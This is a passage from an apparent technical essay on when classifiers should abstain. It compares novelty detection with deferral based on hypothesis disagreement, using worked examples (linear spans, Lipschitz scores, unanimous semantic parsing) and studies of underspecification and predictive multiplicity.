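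The bound is informative but approximate, because a more flexible classifier might find a boundary that a linear one misses. The researchers took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on ImageNet-OOD, which contains other, similar classes. Even for the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2, this irreducible error was more than 5%.

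Real detectors fall well short of the oracle, mainly because most features are irrelevant to the task. Unfamiliar images may differ from familiar ones in only a few directions of the feature space, but the Mahalanobis distance adds up differences in all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They ran it on familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

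A designer can't do the same in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the inputs the rule is meant to detect. The directions also don't transfer to other collections. The 32 that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals.

Later work mostly supports this finding. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear detectors to both familiar and unfamiliar images. For ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC was 0.989 when the fitting data included other images from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test, and 0.917 when the unfamiliar images came only from other datasets. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A distance score that used no unfamiliar data reached 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.808 on CIFAR-100. Fitting on unfamiliar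 images therefore helped slightly with new datasets on ImageNet but hurt on CIFAR-100. Since the oracle also trains and tests on the same unfamiliar dataset, some of its lead probably comes from recognising that dataset, and a detector in real use is unlikely to come close to its performance.

Other poor results come from faults in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found that a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The benchmark counted memos as unfamiliar, but the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was right to accept them. With memos removed and the classifier retrained, the AUROC was 0.911. The gap that Li, Lu and colleagues describe remained after this correction. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with access to the answers scored between 0.87 and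 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it.

Mahalanobis scores can also be improved without any unfamiliar data. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 models and found that scaling every feature vector to the same length, as Sun and colleagues do, consistently improves the scores. This counts against the broader claim that the whole approach is misguided. Rescaling would not help the aeroplane, cat and truck classifier, though, because it cannot separate dogs from cats when their features coincide.

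### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A generative model avoids one of these problems because it learns from the inputs alone, with no labels that could lead it to ignore most of the picture. But a model that describes the familiar inputs more accurately does not always detect unfamiliar ones better. Li, Lu and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2. The generative model is also a Gaussian, and its only adjustable parameter is its mean, μ. All three distributions have variance 1.

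The most accurate model has μ = 0. Its unfamiliarity score rises with distance from 0 in either direction, so −2 and 2 get the same score, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model with μ far to the left describes the familiar inputs very poorly, but its score rises steadily from left to right, which is the ideal order for this task. As μ moves further left, the AUROC approaches 0.921.

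This is because the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio, *p*(*x* | unfamiliar)/*p*(*x*), and a density model supplies only the denominator. However, the example slightly favors the distorted model. Moving μ to the left helps only because the unfamiliar inputs are known to lie on the right. If their mean were −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 0.855, while the distorted one would score about 0.08. The accurate model is the safer choice here for a designer who has no idea where unfamiliar inputs will lie.

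The experiments with real images are more convincing. Li, Lu and colleagues modelled ImageNet features with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis score does, and then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As the model's fit to the familiar data got worse, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The models that fit the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as the fit improved. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, was trained on ImageNet and detected plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on them.

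One problem is that a density model captures detail irrelevant to what the designer wants to detect. Suppose half the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds, with every breed equally common within its half. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. It will then rate every dog as more unusual than every cat, which doesn't help it detect unfamiliar animals such as horses.

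Some researchers propose testing whether an input is *typical* instead of whether its density is high. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all draws from a standard Gaussian have a length close to 100. The point with all coordinates at zero has the highest density, but it is atypical because its length is 0. A test based on length would reject it, but a test based on the average coordinate, which is close to 0 for nearly all draws, would accept it. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 would pass the length test because its length is exactly 100, but it would fail the other test because its average is far too high. Someone still has to choose which property to test, just as with features.

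### The case for refusing unfamiliar inputs

Despite these weaknesses, novelty-based abstention has an advantage over ambiguity-based deferral. It doesn't need a hypothesis about the correct label, so it can abstain on an input that none of the available labels fits, such as the farm vehicle in the tank example.

The rule is also easy to add to an existing system. Hendrickx et al. call this kind of component a separated rejector. It examines each input first and passes only the accepted ones to the classifier. It works with any classifier, can be trained without changing it, and makes the reason for each refusal clear. But it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier consistently mislabels Soviet tanks under cloud, a rejector that looks only at similarity to the training data will keep accepting them.

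The rule also doesn't require the correct hypothesis to be in the learner's set. When Ann and Bob were both instigators, which none of the hypotheses about the bar allowed, the memorising learner would have avoided all four of the enumeration algorithm's errors, but it would have had to ask about every group once. Avoiding errors still depends on how the inputs are represented. The memorising learner describes each night only by who is present, so if fights also depended on whether the football was on, it could give a wrong answer for a group it had seen many times.

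## Unfamiliar inputs on which all consistent hypotheses agree

An input can be unlike anything in the training data and still get the same output from every hypothesis consistent with that data. Answering such an input is safe for the same reason that the zero-error guarantee holds. If the training outputs are right and the correct rule is one of the learner's hypotheses, the output they agree on is correct. This argument doesn't depend on how far the input is from the training data.

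### A far input with one answer and a near input with many

A linear example without noise makes the point in a few lines. Each input is a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂), and each hypothesis is a pair of weights that gives the output

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The learner has one training example, the input (1, 0) with output 2. A hypothesis fits this example if *w*₁ = 2, whatever *w*₂ is. At (100, 0), every consistent hypothesis gives 100 × 2 + 0 × *w*₂ = 200, so the learner can answer, although the input is 99 away from its only example. At (1, 1), which is only 1 away, the output is 2 + *w*₂, and even at (1, 0.001) it is 2 + 0.001*w*₂. Both outputs could be any number because nothing limits *w*₂.

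With more training examples, the consistent hypotheses agree on every input in the *span* of the training inputs and on no others. The span contains every input that can be made by multiplying training inputs by constants and adding the results. If a new input is *a*₁ times one training input plus *a*₂ times another, every consistent hypothesis gives it *a*₁ times the first output plus *a*₂ times the second, because linear rules preserve multiples and sums. If the new input lies outside the span, some direction *v* is at right angles to every training input but not to the new one. Adding a multiple of *v* to the weights leaves the training outputs unchanged but can change the output for the new input by any amount. In the example, the span is the horizontal axis and *v* is (0, 1).

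Consistent hypotheses can agree far from the data even when the rules are nonlinear. Li and colleagues also describe a learner that predicts the distance from any place on a flat map to a fixed, hidden point. Suppose its measurements show that (0, 0) and (6, 0) are both 5 units from the point, which must then be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). Every place on the horizontal axis is equally far from both candidates, so the learner can answer for (1003, 0), nearly a thousand units from anything it has measured. It can't answer for (0, 1), which is 4.2 units from one candidate and 5.8 from the other. One more measurement anywhere off the axis determines the position, and the learner can then answer everywhere.

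### Where the argument can fail

The weakest premise is that the correct rule is in the set. Suppose *x*₁ is the weight hanging from a spring, in kilograms, and the output is how far the spring stretches, in centimetres. All the consistent hypotheses agree that 100 kilograms will stretch it by 200 centimetres, but a real spring may well snap before then. More measurements with small weights wouldn't reveal this, since they would all fit *w*₁ = 2. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that notices when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, but this learner couldn't notice the problem until someone hung a heavy weight on the spring. A distance rule would have made it abstain at 100 kilograms, simply because nobody had tested a weight like that.

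The argument requires less than realizability. The shared answer is correct as long as one consistent hypothesis is right about that input, even if it is wrong about others. A linear rule can be right about the spring at 3 kilograms although no linear rule is right at every weight. This may be why unanimity can work well with models that researchers know to be false. But the hypotheses agree at 100 kilograms just as they do at 3, so the learner cannot tell from their agreement where they stop being right.

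The assumption that the training outputs are correct matters more for inputs further from the training data. If someone recorded 2.1 instead of 2, every consistent hypothesis has *w*₁ = 2.1 and gives 210 at (100, 0), so an error of 0.1 in the data becomes an error of 10. If the learner instead allows for errors of up to 0.1 in either direction around a recorded 2, it has to keep every *w*₁ between 1.9 and 2.1, and the outputs at (100, 0) range from 190 to 210. If it can answer only when its output is guaranteed to be within 1 of the truth, it can go only as far as (10, 0). Noise therefore restores a distance limit, even along the one direction in which exact data would determine the output.

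Finally, all the consistent hypotheses have to agree, and agreement within an ensemble doesn't guarantee that. If training is biased toward small weights, for example, every model will have *w*₂ = 0 and output 2 at (1, 1), even though the data don't determine the output there.

### How the hypothesis set controls what passes

A small change to the hypothesis set can remove all of this agreement. If each hypothesis also adds a constant *b* to its output, the training example requires only that *w*₁ + *b* = 2. The output at (100, 0) is then 2 + 99*w*₁, which can be any number. The hypotheses now agree only at the training input instead of along an infinite line. A second example, (2, 0) with output 4, restores agreement along the line.

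Li and colleagues give an example in which adding hypotheses prevents a mistake. The input is a single number, and the learner has seen that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4. If it considers only straight lines, one line fits, and the learner confidently answers 5/3 for an input of 1. If it also considers rules that output the distance from an unknown number *c*, then *c* = 4 fits both examples and gives 3 for an input of 1. The two rules disagree, so the learner asks for the correct answer, which is 3. However, the line and the distance rule agree only at 2 and 8, so the learner can't answer any new input until it has asked about one.

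At the far end of this scale, the set contains every possible function, so the hypotheses consistent with the training data agree only on the training inputs. This happened to the bar owner who allowed every assignment of fights to groups.

### When the two rules coincide

One hypothesis set, more flexible than linear rules but more restricted than arbitrary functions, makes disagreement on an input depend on the input's distance from the training points. With two classes, each hypothesis is a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The score must equal +1 or −1 at each training point, according to its label, and must be *L*-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.

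There are infinitely many of these scores, but two of them are enough to decide where all of them agree. Write *d*ᵢ for the distance from the new input *x* to the training point with label *y*ᵢ. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, set out the classical result that the lowest and highest consistent scores at *x* are

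lowest(*x*) = max over *i* of (*y*ᵢ − *L* *d*ᵢ)

highest(*x*) = min over *i* of (*y*ᵢ + *L* *d*ᵢ)

Both functions are themselves consistent, and every other consistent score lies between them. The agreement region follows in three steps:

1. If *x* is less than 1/*L* from a positive training point, the lowest score is at least 1 − *L* *d*ᵢ, which is above zero. Every consistent score is therefore positive.
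2. If *x* is less than 1/*L* from a negative training point, the highest score is at most −1 + *L* *d*ᵢ, which is below zero. Every consistent score is therefore negative.
3. If *x* is more than 1/*L* from every training point, every term in the formula for the lowest score is below zero and every term in the formula for the highest is above it. The two functions give *x* different labels, so the learner defers.

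The agreement region is therefore the union of the balls of radius 1/*L* around the training points. The balls exclude their surfaces because one of the extreme scores is zero at a distance of exactly 1/*L* from the nearest training point, and a score of zero gives neither label. At a point *x* inside a ball, the shared label is that of the nearest training point. If the nearest point had the other label, *x* would be less than 1/*L* from that point too, and every score at *x* would have to be both positive and negative.

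So a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example, and abstains when that example is at least 1/*L* away, is ambiguity-based deferral with this hypothesis set. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) showed that the boundary between the classes must lie at least 1/*L* from every training point, and that the nearest-neighbour classifier is a special case of their Lipschitz classifier. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) reports that the score halfway between the two extremes classifies every input as the nearest neighbour does. A learner that isn't allowed to defer could also use that score on inputs at least 1/*L* from every training example, but there it would be choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

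The equivalence requires training points with opposite labels to be at least 2/*L* apart, because a score has to drop from +1 to −1 between them. If they are closer, no hypothesis fits the data. In the tank example, the Soviet and American training photographs are 2.83 apart, which limits the radius to 1.41. The distance rule used a threshold of 3, so no set of Lipschitz scores corresponds to it. With a threshold of 1.41, the rule would have blocked the cloudy Soviet tank, at a distance of 2, as well as the extreme tank and the farm vehicle. The derivation also applies only to the single nearest neighbour, so it doesn't cover detectors that use the 50th nearest.

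Using a distance threshold means assuming that the correct rule's label never changes within that distance of a training example. The choice of distance is part of the assumption. Sanjuan and colleagues allow distances that ignore some features, and they note that two inputs at distance zero must then get the same score. If the distance between photographs measured only brightness, the cloudy photograph of the Soviet tank would be at distance zero from the American training photograph, and every consistent score would label it "American". The nearest-neighbour rule would accept the Soviet photograph as familiar and make the same mistake.

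For the linear hypotheses, a matching measure of novelty is an input's distance from the span, which here is the horizontal axis. If the learner knows that *w*₂ lies between −*R* and *R*, the outputs of consistent hypotheses at an input differ by at most 2*R* times this distance. The distance is 0 for (100, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so only (1, 1) is novel. Sanjuan and colleagues give a similar bound for Lipschitz scores, where the gap is at most 2*L* times the distance to the nearest training point.

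### Unanimous prediction on new sentences

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies this kind of agreement to semantic parsing, the task of translating a question into a formal query that a database can run. It treats a phrase as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols called predicates. Each hypothesis assigns every word a fixed, possibly empty collection of predicates, and the output for a phrase is the sum of the collections assigned to its words.

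In the paper's running example, the training data maps "cities in Iowa" to {city, IA}, "cities in Ohio" to {city, OH} and "area of Iowa" to {area, IA}, but doesn't show which word contributes which predicate. Four hypotheses fit, because "city" could come from either "cities" or "in", and "area" from either "area" or "of". For the new phrase "area of Ohio", all four give {area, OH}. The learner can also reach this answer by subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio", adding "area of Iowa", and then doing the same with the outputs. This is the span condition again, with word counts as the inputs.

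The phrase "area in Ohio" consists entirely of familiar words and, like "area of Ohio", shares two of its three words with a training phrase, so a novelty rule based on shared words would treat the two phrases alike. But the four hypotheses give "area in Ohio" four different outputs, depending on whether "area" contributes anything and whether "in" contributes "city". The learner should therefore answer "area of Ohio" and defer on "area in Ohio".

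A realistic vocabulary allows far too many hypotheses to list, and Khani and colleagues found two ways to check whether they agree without listing them. One method gives each predicate a random number, which turns every output into a single total, and then computes the largest and smallest totals that any consistent hypothesis can produce for the new phrase. If these two totals are equal, all consistent hypotheses give the same output, because the probability that two different outputs have the same total is zero. This method requires solving two optimisation problems per phrase, which can be slow.

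The faster method lets hypotheses assign fractional amounts of a predicate. Any mixture of two consistent hypotheses is then also consistent, so the consistent hypotheses form a convex set. The learner takes one hypothesis from the interior of this set and a second at random from a small ball around it, and answers whenever the two agree. If any consistent hypotheses disagree about a phrase, those that agree with the first pick form a slice with zero volume, so the second pick has zero probability of landing in it. Similarly, in the first linear example, two random values of *w*₂ will almost certainly give different outputs at (1, 1). Agreement between two neural networks does not guarantee that all consistent hypotheses agree.

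The main test used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. Khani and colleagues report a precision (the share of the system's answers that are correct) of 100%. Recall (the share of all questions it answers correctly) was 70% for the predicates alone and 59% for complete queries. So the system produced about 165 complete queries, all correct, and none for the other 115 or so questions. The best parser of the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%, which for 280 questions would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures aren't quite comparable, partly because the other systems relied on more hand-designed features. They suggest using unanimity to certify some of an ordinary parser's answers, or sending the uncertified questions to a person.

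The guarantee didn't strictly apply here, because the assumption about words is false. "Largest" has to become "longest" in "largest river" and "biggest" in "largest city", so Khani and colleagues used pairs of adjacent words as the basic units. They also merged two predicates and removed training examples that their model couldn't fit. The model made no errors in about 165 answers, but its true error rate could still be as high as 1.8% (at 95% confidence). This result is encouraging, but weaker than the guarantee that would follow from the theorem if its premises held.

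Other experiments used artificial data, where the premises did hold. Khani and colleagues compared unanimity with a method similar to confidence-based rejection, which fits one best mapping and abstains when its outputs are too far from whole numbers. They drew 100 random subsets of the training data and picked the one that favoured unanimity most. On that subset, the single mapping made errors at every threshold, while unanimous prediction made none. Because the subset was chosen this way, the result shows that this can happen but not how often. On the subset that was worst for unanimity, unanimous prediction still had 100% precision but lower recall.

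Khani and colleagues also let an adversary corrupt the training outputs. If the number of added or deleted predicates has a known limit, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data to within that many changes. Precision stayed at 100%, and recall fell as the limit rose. The fast method can't do this, because once any mismatch is allowed, slightly altered versions of a fractional hypothesis still fit, and they never agree exactly. For that method, Khani and colleagues propose removing any training example whose output the remaining examples don't determine.

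The learner can also use the span condition to choose which inputs to have labelled. A label for an input inside the span adds no information, however unusual the input looks, because the learner can already infer that label. When the system requested labels only for inputs outside the span, it reached the same recall with half as many labelled examples as when it chose inputs at random.

### What a narrower set costs

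A system with a narrower hypothesis set can answer more unfamiliar inputs, because fewer hypotheses could disagree, but the set is also more likely to exclude the correct rule. Both effects occur in GeoQuery. The three training phrases about Ohio and Iowa determine the meaning of "Ohio" on its own if words can only add predicates, but not if words can also subtract them, because "Ohio" and "Iowa" could then each contribute an extra predicate, such as "city", that the other words in the phrases cancel. The system can therefore answer one more input with the narrower set. But GeoQuery has a predicate that appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun, and a hypothesis in which words only add predicates can't express that. Khani and colleagues found that the wider set, which allows subtraction, modelled the real data better.

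For Lipschitz scores, doubling *L* admits rules that change twice as fast but halves the radius of every ball. With ten features, this shrinks each ball to about a thousandth of its former volume. Halving *L* does the reverse. If *L* is so small that no score fits the training data, the designer can tell that the set is too narrow. But if *L* is just large enough to fit the data and still too small for the correct rule, the designer gets no such warning. A set that is too wide produces many deferrals, which the designer can see. When errors are serious, this is a reason to start with the wider set and narrow it only on evidence about the task.

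Some narrowing of the hypotheses is unavoidable, because every input is new in some respect. Daniel Filan makes this point in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with an AI safety researcher. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer almost every day than ever before. Suppose a system has learned that Filan wants a high bank balance. His past behaviour fits "always high" and "high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that" equally well. If the learner keeps both hypotheses, they will disagree on every input once the blockchain reaches that length.

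Armstrong replies that the learner should ignore hypotheses that flip for no apparent reason, as people do in empirical science, unless there is some sign of a flip in the evidence. If Filan wanted a low balance after some date, he argues, that preference should have shown in his behaviour. This rule is sensible for blockchains, and a learner that rejected it could never act. But it narrows the set of hypotheses using a human judgement about which features matter, as Armstrong acknowledges. Filan contrasts the blockchain case with a new situation in which someone has switched off everybody's consciousness. A learner trained only on conscious people would have no more evidence about that change than about the next block in the chain.

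## Familiar-looking inputs on which consistent hypotheses disagree

Consistent hypotheses can also disagree on an input that is close to the training data. The Soviet tank under cloud was a mild example, since a stricter distance threshold would have blocked it. A stricter threshold hardly helps with more realistic inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge to be cancerous. In a simplified version of this case, every malignant lesion in the training photographs has an irregular border and an ink mark, and every benign lesion has neither. A hypothesis that uses only the border and one that uses only the ink both fit the data. They disagree about an unmarked lesion with an irregular border, although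 irregular borders and unmarked lesions are both common in the training set.

In this example, 102 numbers describe each photograph. The border and ink numbers are close to +1 for malignant training photographs and −1 for benign ones. The other 100 describe features such as lighting, skin tone and hair, and they vary independently with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two training photographs of the same class then averages about 200, nearly all from those 100 numbers. The unmarked irregular lesion differs from the malignant photographs in its ink number, which adds 2² = 4, and from the benign ones in its border number, which also adds 4. Its average squared distance from either class is therefore about 204. A distance threshold that blocked most photographs like this one would also block a large share of ordinary ones.

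Consistent hypotheses can also disagree when no features conflict, because the training data can leave open where to divide a crowded region. Suppose each hypothesis is a cut-off on a blood test, and the training data are 1,000 patients with values evenly spaced from 0.01 to 10.00. Everyone up to 5.00 was healthy and everyone from 5.01 upwards was ill. Any cut-off between those two values fits, so the consistent hypotheses disagree about a new patient at 5.005. That patient is only 0.005 from the nearest training example, the same distance as any other patient halfway between two neighbours. More data would shrink this gap, but with other hypothesis sets the disagreement affects many more inputs. On El-Yaniv and Wiener's two arcs, consistent straight lines disagreed about almost every new input, however large the training set.

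### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data uses the wrong feature. The real ink marks are their example of a structural failure. A doctor's judgement may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, and every network trained on them should have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, the data lack the combinations of features that would separate a good feature from a bad one, so networks trained in the same way can go wrong in different ways.

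Accuracy on ordinary test images may not reveal this. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for near-optimal models that rely on different input features, and distinguishes them from models that give different predictions. The border and ink hypotheses rely on different features but make the same predictions until someone photographs an irregular lesion with no ink markings.

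D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

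The researchers also measured how often two of the networks labeled the same image differently. Pairs of ResNets disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary images and 50.9% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. On ordinary images of the classes that ObjectNet covers, they disagreed 24.5% of the time. Among 30 versions of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger dataset, pairs disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary images and 25.3% of ObjectNet images. Disagreement rises with unfamiliarity, but a rule that abstained only on unfamiliar images would have let through the ordinary images on which a pair of ResNets disagreed, about one in six.

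Two networks can agree and both be wrong. A pair of ResNets agreed on 84.0% of ordinary images, but each was right on only about 75.9%, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least about 8.1% of the images.

### Predictive multiplicity

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure disagreement among all the good models in a hypothesis set instead of a sample of them. They start from the most accurate classifier, *h*₀, and collect every classifier whose error rate on the training data is at most ε higher. If *h*₀ makes no errors and ε = 0, this collection is the version space. Over *n* training examples, they define two quantities:

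ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *h* of 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the two classifiers give different labels and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of examples whose label at least one competing classifier would change, and the competitor can differ from one example to the next. So a learner that deferred whenever any competing classifier gave a different label would have a coverage of 1 minus the ambiguity on these examples. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that any single competitor would change.

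Their smallest example has 100 data points, 25 at each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The label is positive when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. No straight line separates the classes. Four linear classifiers tie for best, and each gets the 25 points at a different location wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because there is no point on which all four agree. A new input at any of these locations would have 25 exact copies in the training data, so every distance rule would accept it.

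The main experiments are about predicting recidivism, which means whether a person who has been through the justice system will offend again. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed their prediction, and checked whether its error rate was within the tolerance. This is El-Yaniv and Wiener's lazy test with some errors allowed. On a well-known dataset built around COMPAS, an American risk-assessment tool, a tolerance of one percentage point gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by race in a version of the COMPAS data about violent crime, where it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

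Marx and colleagues then tried a less computationally demanding method, fitting 1,100 models with different settings of a standard regression technique and counting conflicts among their predictions. On the first COMPAS dataset, this method found an ambiguity of only 10%, compared with 44% for the exact search. Even a large ensemble can therefore miss most of the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model.

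But part of the 44% isn't disagreement about what the data show. The best classifier, *h*₀, was wrong about roughly a third of the people. Two classifiers can give different labels only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can be at most 2 × (error rate of *h*₀) + ε, or about 66% here. Inaccurate models can therefore disagree often. If half of some group go on to be rearrested, predicting "yes" for all of them is as accurate as predicting "no". Two models that differ in this way count as conflicting, although both would assign the group a probability of 50% if they could output probabilities.

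Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, reach a less alarming conclusion from more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. They found that having many similarly accurate models does not necessarily lead to severe conflict between predictions, and that their models agreed substantially more often than they would in the worst case. However, they measured how often two models agree, which is a less strict test than ambiguity. If 100 models each departed from *h*₀ on a different 1% of people, any two would agree on 98% of people, but the ambiguity would be 100%. Where models conflict, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This resolves the conflict in the inmate's favour without determining which model is right.

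### How often current models disagree

More recent measurements show that disagreement varies widely with the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical image collections and four network designs. Within a combination, only the starting weights of the last layer differed, and almost none of the networks differed significantly in accuracy from the best one. The share of test images on which the 50 networks failed to agree unanimously ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound, a collection with only 546 training examples.

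Lockfisch and colleagues also tested a rule that answers only when every member of a small ensemble agrees. It answered for fewer images, but a larger share of its answers was correct. On some chest X-rays, however, the members all agreed on a wrong answer, and the rule could not detect these errors.

Versions of a language model trained with different random seeds can make the same error more often than they disagree. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards, on a range of tasks with five seeds for each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05%, and two versions disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions. These figures imply that two versions gave the same wrong answer to 12.3% of the questions, so comparing them would expose only about a sixth of either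 one's errors. On a harder task about word meanings, where accuracy was 68.4%, the versions disagreed on 20.9% of items.

These results don't fit a rule of thumb, cited by Lockfisch and colleagues, that independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. The rule holds for ensembles whose probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the ensemble is right. RoBERTa on BoolQ had an error rate of 15% and a disagreement rate of 5%, and the ResNets on ordinary images had rates of 24% and 16%. Using disagreement to estimate the error rate would have given too low a figure in both cases.

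Separately developed language models disagree more. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across 14 disciplines. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% still disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the range was 17% to 32%. The prompts were fixed and the models did not sample their answers at random, so chance can't explain the disagreement. The choice of model can also change a scientific result. When Yang and Wang had eight models grade essays from a trial of a reading programme, the programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. These models didn't share one training set, so they are at best a rough stand-in for a version space.

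Better models may disagree less without their agreement being more reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but 0.07 between a leading model and an openly available one. In a small sample of 46 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, and the two models chose the same wrong option on 10. An ensemble for detecting ambiguity should probably include dissimilar models, even if some are weaker, although it would then defer more often.

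### Telling disagreement from label noise

Averaging the predictions of several hypotheses hides the difference between label noise and disagreement. When an input is equally likely to have either label, as with the blurred tank photographs, every good hypothesis assigns each label a probability of 50%, so the average is 50%. The average is also 50% when half the hypotheses predict "malignant" with certainty and the other half predict "benign" with certainty.

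Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, separates the two. For two classes, a probability *p* has the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy of the models' average prediction splits into two parts:

*H*(average of *p*) = average of *H*(*p*) + mutual information

The first part, the expected entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain if somebody revealed which model was right. The mutual information is what a label for this input would tell the learner, on average, about which model is right. Here are three cases with two equally plausible models:

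| Case | Model A | Model B | Entropy of average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A confidence threshold on the average prediction cannot distinguish the three cases, because the average is 0.5 in each. Suppose a person labels the input "positive". In the first case, the learner gains nothing. In the second, it can discard model B. In the third, model A becomes nine times as plausible as model B, and the average prediction for an identical input then rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

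A wrong training label can itself produce disagreement. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026), outliers whose labels none of the good models can predict may cause those models to vary widely nearby, and correcting the outliers can reduce the variation. More labels don't always resolve disagreement, even when the labels are correct. In the example with four locations, the labels are perfectly regular, but more data in the same proportions would leave the four linear classifiers tied because none of them is the correct rule.

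A detector that relies on uncertainty can confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, although the dataset records a single label for each. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and measured how uncertain several networks were about them. On average, the networks were much more uncertain about them than about other ImageNet images, as they should be when two labels are equally good. But these photographs come from the same collection the networks trained on. When the researchers used the uncertainty scores to separate them from images of new classes in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

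A learner that refused such a photograph as unfamiliar would be mistaken about the cause of its uncertainty, and asking a person to pick a single label would be nearly pointless. The learner would do better to output both labels. Mutual information should help here, because it stays low when the models agree that either label would do.

Li, Lu and colleagues object that mutual information does not measure novelty either. As a learner trains on more familiar data, its plausible models converge and disagree less, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In their experiment with a small classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data brought its detection of unfamiliar inputs closer to that of a single model. The objection is sound for novelty, but the models converge only if the data can distinguish between them. If ink and irregular borders always occur together,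 even a million more photographs will not rule out either hypothesis, and the two will still disagree about the unmarked lesion.

### Would a joint density model notice the conflict?
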